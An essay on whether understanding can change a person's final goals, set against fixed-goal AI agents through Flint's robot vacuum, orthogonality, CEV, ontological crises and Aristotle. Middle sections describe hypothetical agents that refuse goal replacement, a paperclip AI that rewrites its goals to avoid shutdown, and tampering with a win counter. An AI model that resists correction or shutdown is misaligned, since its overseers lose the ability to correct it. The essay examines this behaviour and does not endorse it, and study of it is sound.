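# Growing wiser and growing more capable: whether a person's goals can be reshaped by understanding

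## The question: what a person has that a robot vacuum lacks

People change over a lifetime both in what they can do and in what they care about. A woman may learn a trade, save money and reason more carefully, and so get more of what she wanted at twenty. She may also find at fifty that she no longer wants it. Illness, habit and age explain some changes in what people want, but others seem to happen because a person comes to understand something about the world or her own life. Moral philosophers have often counted such growth as part of wisdom. They disagree about whether it is more than an increase in competence, and there is no settled account of which minds are capable of it.

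*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* (2022), Alex Flint's essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI, illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment about a household robot. The robot maps a house, locates itself on the map, then plans and follows a route for vacuuming the floor. It has an explicit goal, a planning program, a model of its surroundings, and a method for updating that model with each sensor reading. Flint asked what it would mean to develop such a machine "in the direction of wisdom". An engineer could give it an accurate floorplan of the entire surface of the Earth and, if the planning program could not handle so large a map, replace it with a faster one that still searched for ways to get floors clean. The improved robot might then vacuum the whole planet, but however long it ran, it would never develop a new understanding of what clean floors are for.

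Flint compared the robot vacuum with a man who has spent his whole life conforming to the social conventions of the place where he grew up. If this man grows wiser, one would hope that he sees a bigger picture, finds some courage, learns where he stands in history, and comes to regard convention as useful but not as the point of living. He would then live for other things. Gaining only more knowledge and better tools for conforming would be a poor substitute. Flint thought that people can become more aware of the world and their place in it in a way that "reshapes the goals we've lived by rather than merely serving them".

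He anticipated the obvious reply that courage and a sense of history are human ideas of wisdom, and that it is parochial to expect them of a vacuum cleaner. He readily granted this. But then there is no point in asking what a wiser vacuum would want, since anyone can tell its goal from its design.

The comparison is suggestive but leaves a lot open. The vacuum's designers put its goal where no sensor reading could alter it, so it is unsurprising that learning doesn't change the goal. A person also differs from a vacuum in many ways, such as having feelings, a language, friends and conflicting wants, and any or none of these might be what matters.

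### Goals, capability and extrapolation

A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake. A woman who plays the piano in the evenings because she loves playing has playing as a final goal. An *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it helps her reach another goal. She wants the tuner to come on Thursday, but if she gave up the piano, she would no longer want him to come. *Capability* is the power to reach whatever goals one has, through knowledge, reasoning, skill or resources. Piano lessons increase her capability, and so does money for a better instrument.

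In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is a large part of capability. Such skill can serve any end. He argued that a possible mind could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, and he called this the orthogonality thesis.

Learning changes instrumental goals all the time. If a pianist learns that her tuner has retired, she calls another one, and nobody would say that her values have changed. So a person who learns something and then pursues something different has not necessarily changed her final goals. Bostrom also pointed out that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are, so a discovery about them can look like a change in them. A lawyer who leaves his firm to make furniture may have stopped caring about prestige,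 or he may have found out that he never cared about it much. An observer could not tell which had happened, and quite possibly the lawyer could not either.

The example of the conformist has this problem. If he followed local customs only because he thought they would win him respect, and then learned they would not, his change of life is like the pianist's change of tuner. The example works only if he wanted to conform for its own sake, or at least came to want that after years of practice. Flint seems to intend this, since the man learns that convention lacks "ultimate" importance.

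*Extrapolation* means working out what a person would want after some specified change, such as knowing more or reflecting for longer. People do it for each other every day. In an example from *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so the helper brings lemonade, guessing that the friend would have asked for it if he had known. A helper might also imagine changes other than learning facts. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. A campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts out of kindness might stop if he saw how much bitterness towards their wearers lay behind his campaign. Arbital lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered,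 and more self-knowledge, together with some gain in self-control.

The lemonade doesn't change the friend's final goals, since he wanted something pleasant to drink and got it. The revenge and the green shoes are harder to classify. The avenger may have wanted his family safe all along and learned that revenge would not protect them, or he may have wanted his rivals to suffer and stopped wanting that. The word "extrapolation" covers both cases, which is one reason discussions of a person's wiser self so easily shift from describing better means to describing different ends.

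Flint was writing about the most ambitious use of the idea, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree. He appealed to these wiser selves because he trusted neither present opinion nor the programmers. People still remembered segregated buses, and he expected later generations to be just as appalled by something that seemed normal in 2004. He therefore thought that any list of moral principles written into the machine would preserve its writers' mistakes.

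The vacuum poses a problem for this plan because it too can know more and think faster without its goal changing. If the same improvements are to make a person wiser, they must act on something that a person has and the vacuum lacks.

### Three questions that run together

When people ask what a wiser self would want, they are asking three questions at once, and answering one does little to answer the others.

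The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether understanding can change a person's final goals. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and is compatible with some minds, including human ones, having goals that shift as they learn. Bostrom thought that people sometimes change their final goals willingly. Someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. But Bostrom added that such a person may already have had a final goal of becoming someone who cares for another in that way, or of having the experiences and social role of a parent. A sceptic can go much further and say that behind every apparent change of final goals lies a deeper goal that never changed. On this view, the conformist always wanted a life worth living and was mistaken about what such a life contained. This claim is hard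 to refute because a sufficiently vague deeper goal fits any change. For the same reason, it explains very little. The conformist cannot decide whether to go on conforming just from wanting a life worth living.

A person's final goals can change without the person becoming wiser. As Arbital puts it, "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement". The page imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. They would have done well to allow for second thoughts, but not by ordering the machine to adopt whatever people valued a thousand years later. By then, people might have tampered with their own brains and accidentally reduced themselves to blissful idleness. Arbital therefore suggests counting a change as progress when it comes from learning new facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better. This criterion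 concerns how goals change rather than which goals result, and it may not be sufficient. A man might learn many true facts about how confidence tricksters work and come away with nothing but contempt for their victims.

Easy cases are a poor guide to whether someone else can work out beforehand what a person would want with more understanding. A helper can predict the friend's choice of lemonade because so little about the friend has to change. Yudkowsky contrasted cases like that with one in which a hunter-gatherer named Fred, who has never heard of AI, must say how to design one. Fred would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would probably come up with different designs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those later selves. So a person could grow wiser by a route that nobody was able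 to compute in advance. Flint leaned towards that view in a reply to a commenter. He thought that living people do become wise by going through the right experiences, but doubted whether a model of a person could usefully capture the process. The vacuum's extrapolated wishes, by contrast, are trivial to compute because nothing in them changes.

### Capability and goals on a grid

Whether a person's capability rises is one matter, and whether her final goals change is another, so there are four combinations.

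| | Final goals stay the same | Final goals change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rises | A conformist studies the customs of his town and fits in better than ever | A conformist reads and travels widely, and comes to live for something other than fitting in |
| Capability does not rise | An alchemist spends another fruitless decade looking for the philosopher's stone | A man gives up the hatred that had ruled his life, and has no more power than before |

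The vacuum belongs in the upper left, where a gain in skill is not always welcome. In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a race between "human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". He thought that, given enough folly, every increase in skill makes matters worse.

The lower two examples come from Russell's *Knowledge and Wisdom*, an essay on the same theme. One is the men who gave their lives to seeking the philosopher's stone, an end that would have been noble had it been attainable. The other is two men, Mr A and Mr B, whose hatred for each other is destroying both. Each has a long list of the other's vices, partly true and partly false. Hearing that the other says the same of him will at first make each man's hatred worse. But a patient persuader may convince them that the other has no more than the usual share of human wickedness,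 and that the feud harms them both. If this works, Russell wrote, the persuader will have "instilled some fragment of wisdom". Learning that the feud harms him would by itself give Mr A a reason to end it, even if he hated Mr B as much as ever. Learning that Mr B is no more wicked than most people takes away a reason for the hatred itself. Neither lesson makes Mr A any better at ruining Mr B, which is what he used to want.

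Final goals can apparently change without any understanding, so wisdom does not seem to be simply the right-hand column. The usual example is a blow to the head. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railroad worker in Vermont. His doctor, John Harlow, reported that he became fitful, profane and impatient of advice, so much so that his friends called him "no longer Gage" (quoted in Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua, Ratiu and colleagues, 2015, *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*).

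The case is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, Schleim (2022) points out that Harlow's detailed account appeared about twenty years after the accident, that a Harvard surgeon who spent about two months with Gage had declared him fully recovered, and that Gage later held a demanding job driving stagecoaches in Chile. Schleim still thinks Gage probably behaved differently after the injury. But Harlow's description sounds more like a loss of restraint in pursuing desires than a change in the desires themselves.

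A less dramatic but better example comes from *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014), which describes a Dutch patient treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had lived with the disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. About half a year later he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash and bought all the recordings, though music had never mattered much to him and his tastes had stayed fixed for decades. When the stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and his old Dutch songs. This is a single patient, and Mantione and colleagues allow that his new self-confidence may have played a part. But his love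 of Cash's music came and went with the stimulation, while his knowledge of it presumably stayed the same.

He actually belongs in the upper row. The same treatment reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild, from 33 points to 8 on the standard scale, and he became far better able to run his life. So he shares a cell with the conformist who saw beyond convention, because his capability rose and he came to love something new for its own sake, though we aren't tempted to call that love wisdom. Similarly, a badly injured man whose aims changed could share the cell below with Mr A, since the grid shows that goals changed but not how.

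A person can also grow wiser without changing their final goal. An alchemist who realises that the stone cannot exist, and turns to medicine because he had always wanted to relieve suffering, has surely become wiser, but his final goal has not changed. Flint's conformist raises the more puzzling possibility that understanding can change the final goal as well.

Flint did not claim to know how this happens. In the discussion under his essay, he remarked that becoming wiser very often means discovering something in oneself that makes no sense and then somehow resolving it. This may be part of the answer, since a vacuum with one goal and a map has no such conflict to discover, but he offered it only as an observation. He concluded in the essay that no theory exists of "that-which-is-capable-of-becoming-wise", and that CEV works around this gap without filling it. He thought the gap was dangerous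 for anyone who means to build such a system, because a designer who models a person in order to extrapolate the model cannot check whether it has kept the part that could have grown wise.

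## What greater capability does to an agent with fixed goals

Flint's vacuum never acquires a goal other than clean floors because of how it is designed, and the same reason applies to far more capable machines. Economists and computer scientists often describe an agent as having three parts. Its beliefs assign a probability to each way the world might be. Its *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Its planner calculates the expected utility of each available action by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Learning changes the beliefs and, through them, the plan, but it doesn't change the utility function. An agent of this design is a *fixed-goal agent*, whose final goals are separate from its beliefs and stay the same whatever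 it learns.

### The vacuum's arithmetic

Suppose the vacuum has enough battery to clean one room a day. Room A measures 20 square metres and is dirty with probability 0.9. Room B measures 30 square metres and is dirty with probability 0.5, whether or not A is dirty. The vacuum's utility is the number of square metres of dirty floor it cleans. The expected utility of choosing room A is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and that of choosing room B is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the vacuum goes to A.

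An engineer then fits a sensor that shows which rooms are dirty before the vacuum sets off.

| State of the rooms | Probability | Best choice | Square metres cleaned | Contribution to the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 0.45 | B | 30 | 13.5 |
| Only A dirty | 0.45 | A | 20 | 9 |
| Only B dirty | 0.05 | B | 30 | 1.5 |
| Neither dirty | 0.05 | Either | 0 | 0 |

The expected total rises from 18 to 24. The vacuum used to go to room A every day, and now it goes to room B on about half the days. Its utility function hasn't changed, though someone who watched only its movements might conclude that it had come to prefer room B.

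The gain of 6 is the value of the sensor's information. In the standard models, as Bostrom notes, this value is never negative, and information that would never affect a decision is worth nothing. Sensing room A adds nothing here, because a sensor in room B alone would also bring the total to 24: the vacuum would clean B if it were dirty and otherwise may as well try A. Unless it helped the vacuum find dirt, a book explaining why people like clean floors would also be worth nothing, because the vacuum would go to the same rooms after reading it as before.

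Now the engineer offers to replace the goal. Under the new one, the vacuum would protect the residents' quiet by running only when they are out, and would clean 12 square metres a day. The vacuum can evaluate this offer only with its present utility function, which gives 24 for declining and 12 for accepting, so it declines. The residents' quiet doesn't enter the calculation. After a switch the vacuum would presumably rate the switch a success, but that later rating doesn't count in the present decision. A more intelligent vacuum would make the same choice, but would predict the lost square metres more accurately.

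### Why an agent would protect its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals in this way. He set out the steps in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 talk. A system that can rewrite its own software has a strong reason to try, because it could improve everything it does afterwards. But a mistake that changed its goal would make all its later actions bad by the standard of its current goal. It would therefore study itself closely before changing anything, write out its goals explicitly and guard them. Otherwise, for example, an arsonist might persuade an agent that loves books to burn them.

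Even an addition to the goal can count as damage. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being altered to play checkers as well, because the change would make it play less chess.

Omohundro's argument assumes that advanced systems will come to behave as if they had a utility function. He supported this with a theorem from economics, which holds that an agent who does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste her fuel. Omohundro thought a machine that examined its own design would remove as many such weaknesses as its resources allowed. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and may save itself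 effort. If the traveller does want to become consistent, she must give up one of her three preferences, and the theorem doesn't determine which one.

Both writers admitted exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space if it expected never to need that part. It might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and let its enemies know in order to deter them. Bostrom adds that an agent could have the final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a case in which a paperclip-making AI expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once the danger had passed. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes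 the same weight as paperclips, because it expects this to lead to more paperclips.

The vacuum could face a similar threat. Suppose the residents will scrap a noisy vacuum with probability *p* but would certainly keep a quiet one. Keeping the old goal then yields an expected 24 × (1 − *p*) square metres, which falls below 12 once *p* exceeds one half, and the vacuum then accepts the new goal. It would really care about quiet afterwards, but it would have changed only to keep floors clean. In all these exceptions, the agent changes its goal because the change scores better by the old goal, and it doesn't need to see anything good in the new one.

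An agent with several goals is harder to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if staying in existence helps with one of an agent's final goals, it may not help with the whole set. The same is true of refusing to change. A vacuum that wanted clean floors, and also wanted the residents to have the final say over their appliances, would have one reason to refuse the engineer and another to let him proceed. To predict its choice, we would need to know how much weight it gives each goal.

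A more basic objection concerns timing. If the vacuum lets the engineer change its goal on Monday night, it cleans less on Tuesday, but by then it no longer has the goal of cleaning. So it never fails to pursue a goal it has. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue on these grounds in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that an agent can abandon a goal without any failure of means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that the failure happens on Monday, when the vacuum still has its goal and knowingly does something that will prevent the goal from being reached.

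One commenter clarified the disagreement by distinguishing two ways to score the future. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world on day *t*, *U*₀ the agent's present utility function, and *U*ₜ its utility function on day *t*. One kind of agent maximises the expected value of Σ *U*₀(*s*ₜ), which scores every future day by today's goal. The vacuum is this kind of agent, and it refuses the engineer. Another kind maximises the expected value of Σ *U*ₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each day by the agent's goal on that day. It would be eager to change its goal, but only to the one that is easiest to satisfy, such as standing still. Southan suggested that an agent could also judge the future by its present goal and still count that goal's failure as irrelevant once it no longer has the goal. He disputed only the claim that instrumental rationality requires a superintelligence to keep its goals, and allowed that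 it might keep them for other reasons.

He seems to be right that having a goal does not by itself settle how an agent evaluates a future in which the goal is gone. But this gives little hope that the agent would grow wiser, because an agent that is indifferent to losing its goal has no reason to prefer a better goal to a worse one. An agent with *ends-rationality*, which chooses its ends for reasons, would have such a reason, but Southan and his colleagues set this kind of agent aside. Southan thought it trivial that such an agent might change its goals. They did not assume that a superintelligence would have ends-rationality, because the orthogonality thesis does not assume it either.

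### Any goal at any level of skill

The argument about goal preservation concerns what an agent will do over time. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, so it could hold even if every machine's goals drifted.

Bostrom attached minor conditions to the thesis. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis can draw support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but does not depend on it. Even if beliefs alone could move an agent to act, an extremely intelligent agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

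The thesis is plausible mainly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

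This makes the thesis hard to refute. But if some kind of understanding does change what people want, Bostrom's definition leaves it out of intelligence, and the thesis shows only that a very capable agent might lack that understanding.

Some critics have therefore argued that a machine with truly general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals as well as its plans. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) responds with the example of a paperclip maximiser that somebody prompts to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine can consider this, but it judges each goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it nearly always keeps the goal it has. A critic could fairly say that people mean something else when they ask whether a goal is good. The example still shows that a machine can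 often think about its goals without ever asking whether they are good in that sense.

Bostrom concluded that we can't assume a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility, scientific curiosity and a taste for the simple pleasures of life. He thought it might be possible to build one that did, but someone would have to give it those values, and it would probably be easier to build one that cared only about the digits of pi.

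### Reading the goal off the machine

Discussions of AI often feature a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a slot in its software. Anyone who can read the slot knows what Clippy values. Its behaviour is good evidence of its values, but it would have the same values if it never moved.

A better-informed Clippy is easy to describe. An engineer can add knowledge, memory and speed, then check that the goal in its slot is unchanged. But because the goal stays the same, extrapolating what Clippy would choose with perfect information might show how it will get its paperclips, but would reveal nothing new about what it values. This is why Flint thought the vacuum's goal could simply be read from its design.

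People appear to have no such slot for storing a goal, so philosophers have looked to idealised selves to find out what a person really values. If a woman studies for a hundred years and comes to want something her younger self would have found repellent, nobody can compare her new goal with a record of the original, as an engineer could with a machine. The procedure that was meant to reveal her values has partly determined them. Whether it has improved her or replaced her with someone else depends on whether it was a good procedure, and we can't judge that by how well it preserved a goal that was never written down.

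### When the new world has no place for the old goal

A fixed-goal agent's utility function refers to things such as rooms and dirt, which belong to a particular picture of the world, or *ontology*. If the agent learns enough to replace that picture, its goal may no longer refer to anything. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If someone replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, the new theory may contain no atoms of the old sort, leaving the agent unable to tell a good state from a bad one.

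Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house until a prankster upgrades its world model to modern particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of everyday objects with shapes and colours as input. When it receives particles instead, it returns an error and the robot crashes.

De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal. He treated each ontology as a model with a finite number of states. Actions move the model between states, and states produce sensor readings, both with certain probabilities. The utility function assigns values to the old model's states. To value the new model's states, de Blanc looked for a map, φ, that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state's value is then the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

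To find φ, de Blanc used a second map, from old states to new ones, and had a program search for the pair of maps that made the two models match most closely. One can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. He measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and minimised the total.

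De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search kept settling on different answers, so de Blanc ran it ten times and took the best map. That map matched the ends with the ends, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end of the longer corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would have guessed.

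If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would have given the new middle cell a value of about one half. That value comes from de Blanc's standard for a good match, not from the old goal or the discovery of a fifth cell.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, becomes unworkable for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. He knew the problem could be avoided by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which survive any change of theory. He found this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about what happens in the world, and an agent might learn to tamper with the signal. Omohundro had given the same warning about a chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in its register of games won, since it can change the number without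 playing any chess.

An ontological crisis is the closest a fixed-goal agent comes to what Flint described, because a better understanding of the world does disturb its goal. But de Blanc designed his procedure to be conservative, requiring that the translation change almost nothing when the two models have nearly the same structure. When the translation succeeds, the agent has the same goal as before, expressed in new terms. If the old goal could fit the new world in several ways, the agent may end up with a somewhat different goal, but the matching standard used to select it does not measure whether the goal is worth having.

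William Gillis is more hopeful in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*. He argues that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to changes in its values, so a machine firmly attached to making paperclips could never carry out the radical inquiry that would make it dangerous. He is right that an agent does not automatically keep its goal through a scientific revolution. But the corridor agent revises its theory and keeps its goal, so the two can go together at least on a small scale. Even if a paperclip maximiser's goal did change, the new one might be no better.

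Wei Dai thought that people face the same problem and have mostly put it off. In everyday thinking, the world contains oneself, other people and inert matter, and someone's pain is like a label attached to that person, but physics has no such labels. People who learn physics still care about things in the everyday terms and use physics only where it improves their predictions. He doubted that this could last in a future where people might copy themselves many times or merge into group minds. He also thought it possible that there is no principled way to translate human values into the terms of physics, in which case some feelings of nihilism would be justified.

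It is unclear whether anyone has been through such a crisis. LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Wei Dai disagreed, arguing that a world of gods, people and matter differs little from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. A commenter objected that the difference is enormous for someone who had put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, because all she has left is what she used to ignore. Wei Dai doubted that anybody's preferences were ordered like that. But if the entry is right that a former believer has to reconstruct her preferences, she is doing something de Blanc's method does not attempt. She may have to decide what to care about when no translation of her old goal is available.

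### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Engineers could also build a vacuum with an uncertain goal. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.6 that its goal is to maximise clean floors and 0.4 that its goal is to protect the residents' quiet. Then the residents switch it off. Its designers programmed it to assume that residents would do this with probability 0.2 if they mainly want clean floors and 0.8 if they mainly want quiet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its goal is to protect quiet rises to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.73.

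This vacuum will probably start running less in the evenings. It also has a reason to welcome further evidence, because learning which goal is correct helps it achieve that goal. From the outside, it looks much more open-minded than the vacuum that turned the engineer down.

Its openness has strict limits, though. Perhaps the residents really care about an old carpet that vacuuming is slowly ruining. Protecting the carpet is not among the vacuum's candidate goals, so it has a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. The designers also decided what counts as evidence and how many square metres of clean floor an hour of quiet is worth. The vacuum's estimate of its goal can change, but only within this fixed scheme.

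People do something similar when they find out what they wanted all along, like a lawyer who discovers that he never cared much about prestige. This can be a gain in self-knowledge, and many people would call it wisdom. But the lawyer's final goals stay the same, and Flint's conformist was puzzling because of a change in final goals. The lawyer also learns what he wants by consulting his own feelings, while the vacuum learns its goal by watching the residents, because its designers defined that goal as whatever the residents want.

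### Goals that point to someone else

A designer could leave out the list of candidates and give the vacuum the goal of doing whatever its owner wants. It cleans while she wants clean floors, then stops when she has a baby and wants silence. Its behaviour may change completely without any change in its utility function, which has always referred to whatever she wants.

The vacuum's conduct will improve if its owner becomes wiser over twenty years, and worsen just as readily if she becomes petty and vindictive. The growth or decline takes place in the owner. The vacuum only needs to be good at finding out what she wants, which is a matter of capability.

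Greater capability creates a danger here, because a clever machine might find ways to change the owner's wishes. Talking her into liking dust would be easier than cleaning and would satisfy the goal just as well. A designer might therefore have the goal refer to what she would want without the machine's interference, or to what she would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky's CEV is a goal of this last kind, but for humanity instead of one owner. A machine that could never grow wiser itself might still pursue it, provided that people can grow wiser and the machine can work out what they would then want.

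## What wisdom is, and whether it is only a higher kind of cleverness

Whether people can grow wiser depends partly on what wisdom is. If wisdom is only skill at reaching one's goals, then a better sensor makes a vacuum cleaner slightly wiser, and we need another word for what happened to Flint's conformist. If wisdom includes caring about the right things, then becoming more skilled isn't enough to make someone wise.

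People use the word "wisdom" in different senses. *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom* (Swartwood, 2022) notes that Socrates thought himself wise only in that he knew he did not know how to live, which is a kind of humility. We may also call a scientist wise because she understands how the world works. Swartwood imagines a scientist called Glenda, who has mastered chemistry, physics, biology, psychology and mathematics, but is casually cruel, does not know how to handle a quarrel, and values the most minor academic achievement above everything else. She lacks *practical wisdom*, a good grasp of how to live. Flint's question and the long argument about whether wisdom is more than cleverness are both about practical wisdom.

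### Aristotle on clever people

Aristotle raises a puzzle in the *Nicomachean Ethics* about whether practical wisdom is of any use. A good man already does what is just, so he seems not to need it, as a healthy man does not need to know medicine. A man who is not good could obey someone wise, as patients obey their doctors.

Aristotle answers in part that two people can do the same just act though only one of them is just. One pays his debts because the law compels him, while the other chooses to do so for its own sake. Someone who only follows a wise friend's instructions may do everything a good man would do without choosing those acts for their own sake.

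Aristotle then described *cleverness*, the ability to hit whatever target one sets. It deserves praise when the target is noble, but when the target is bad it is mere smartness, or "ruthlessness" in the translation published as *The Intellectual Virtues*. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same ability. Reasoning about what to do must start from a premise about what is best, and Aristotle thought that only a good person can see the right premise, because wickedness leaves people mistaken about it. He concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good. In the next chapter he added the converse, that nobody is good in the strict sense without practical wisdom.

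Aristotle's reason for denying that a bad person can be wise is a claim about psychology, not just a matter of definition. A miser who is brilliant with figures starts all his calculations from the premise that more money is always better, so getting better at calculating will not show him that the premise is wrong. If Aristotle was right, the miser's greed hides the mistake from him, and he would have to become less greedy to see it. Aristotle said little in the chapter to prove this.

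### Whether thinking sets the goal

In the same chapter, Aristotle wrote that virtue, by which he meant good character, makes the goal right, and that practical wisdom makes what leads to it right. His readers have disagreed about this sentence. If he meant it literally, practical wisdom seems to be little more than cleverness in someone whose goals are already good.

Jessica Moss reads the sentence literally in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011). As Sapkota (2016) explains her view in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, character belongs to the part of the soul that has appetites, passions and perceptions, and people form it by habit. Suppose a girl grows up sharing food with the neighbours. Through repetition, she comes to see such behaviour as good before she can say why. Later she uses her intellect to put this into words that she can reason with. When her brother,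 a gambler, asks for a loan, she can work out how to raise the money, and also whether lending it to him would be generous at all. So in Moss's view the intellect both finds means and works out what generosity requires in each case, but it doesn't give the girl the goal of being generous. Moss also cites Aristotle's remarks that people do not deliberate about ends and that reasoning has to start from the goal.

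Sapkota objects that the sentence comes from Aristotle's reply to the puzzle about usefulness. There Aristotle supposes, for the sake of argument, that a man is already good, and points out that even he would need practical wisdom to act on his goals. Since Aristotle goes on to deny that anyone can be fully good without practical wisdom, the sentence does not prove that character supplies the goal unaided. Sapkota also raises the case of the weak-willed man, who knows he should stop at one glass but drinks five. He has the right goal in some sense, although he lacks virtue. Moss could reply that his grasp of the goal is incomplete, but Sapkota argues that habit is then not enough for a complete grasp, and that practical wisdom must provide it.

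*Reason in Action in Aristotle* points out that a neurologist who says one part of the brain regulates fear and another regulates hunger does not mean that the two parts work independently. A few lines after the disputed sentence, Aristotle used the same construction to say that virtue makes a person's *choice* right, yet he clearly believed that a right choice also needs practical wisdom.

These objections show that one sentence cannot settle the matter, but they don't refute Moss. Sapkota admits in a footnote that his view is close to hers. She uses "the goal" for something general, while he uses it for a concrete account of what that consists of. T. H. Irwin, whom Sapkota quotes, thinks that people who deliberate about what promotes happiness find out what happiness consists of. One could accept that and still agree with Moss that nobody reasons their way to wanting a good life in the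 first place.

If the view Moss attributes to Aristotle is right, no argument could by itself give the conformist a new final goal. An argument might still persuade him to leave town, and years among other people might then change his feelings and eventually his goals. Like the vacuum's planner, his intellect would take its goal from elsewhere. But unlike the vacuum, he could change his goals through what he does, because his conduct keeps shaping his character.

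If practical wisdom also judges the goal, thinking can change the goal more directly. The conformist wants to live well and thinks fitting in is a large part of that. When he decides on reflection that it isn't, he stops wanting to fit in for its own sake. A sceptic could still point to a deeper goal that never changed, but that goal would explain as little here as it did before.

### Two people who stay out of the water

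In *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, Hacker-Wright (2023) sets aside what Aristotle meant and argues that reasoning about ends is a distinct power. He borrows an example from Sergio Tenenbaum, in which a man swims through shark-infested water to get a floating five-dollar bill. The swimmer is probably failing by his own standards, because greed has blinded him to how much he values his life. But he might have a fetish for five-dollar bills, or might on reflection be indifferent between a tiny gain and staying alive. He would then have chosen sensible means to what he wants, but Hacker-Wright thinks he would still be irrational, because five dollars is not worth a life.

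Hacker-Wright then compares two women who stay on the shore. One reflects on her preferences and finds she would rather avoid the risk than have the money. The other understands how little five dollars matters in a human life. They behave the same way, but he argues that the second woman has used an ability the first did not need.

Suppose a drug gave both women a passion for five-dollar bills overnight. The first would consult her new preferences and might well dive in. The second could feel the same craving, but if her understanding survived, she could still have grounds for thinking it mistaken. A fixed-goal agent is like the first woman. If an engineer changed its utility function in the same way, it would dive in, and none of its other beliefs would give it grounds for thinking the new values mistaken.

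A critic could say that the second woman merely has one more preference, about her other preferences. Hacker-Wright answers that she has grasped a truth, so his argument depends on there being truths about what matters. It is also unclear whether reasoning about different things requires different powers, since we use the same arithmetic for debts and distances.

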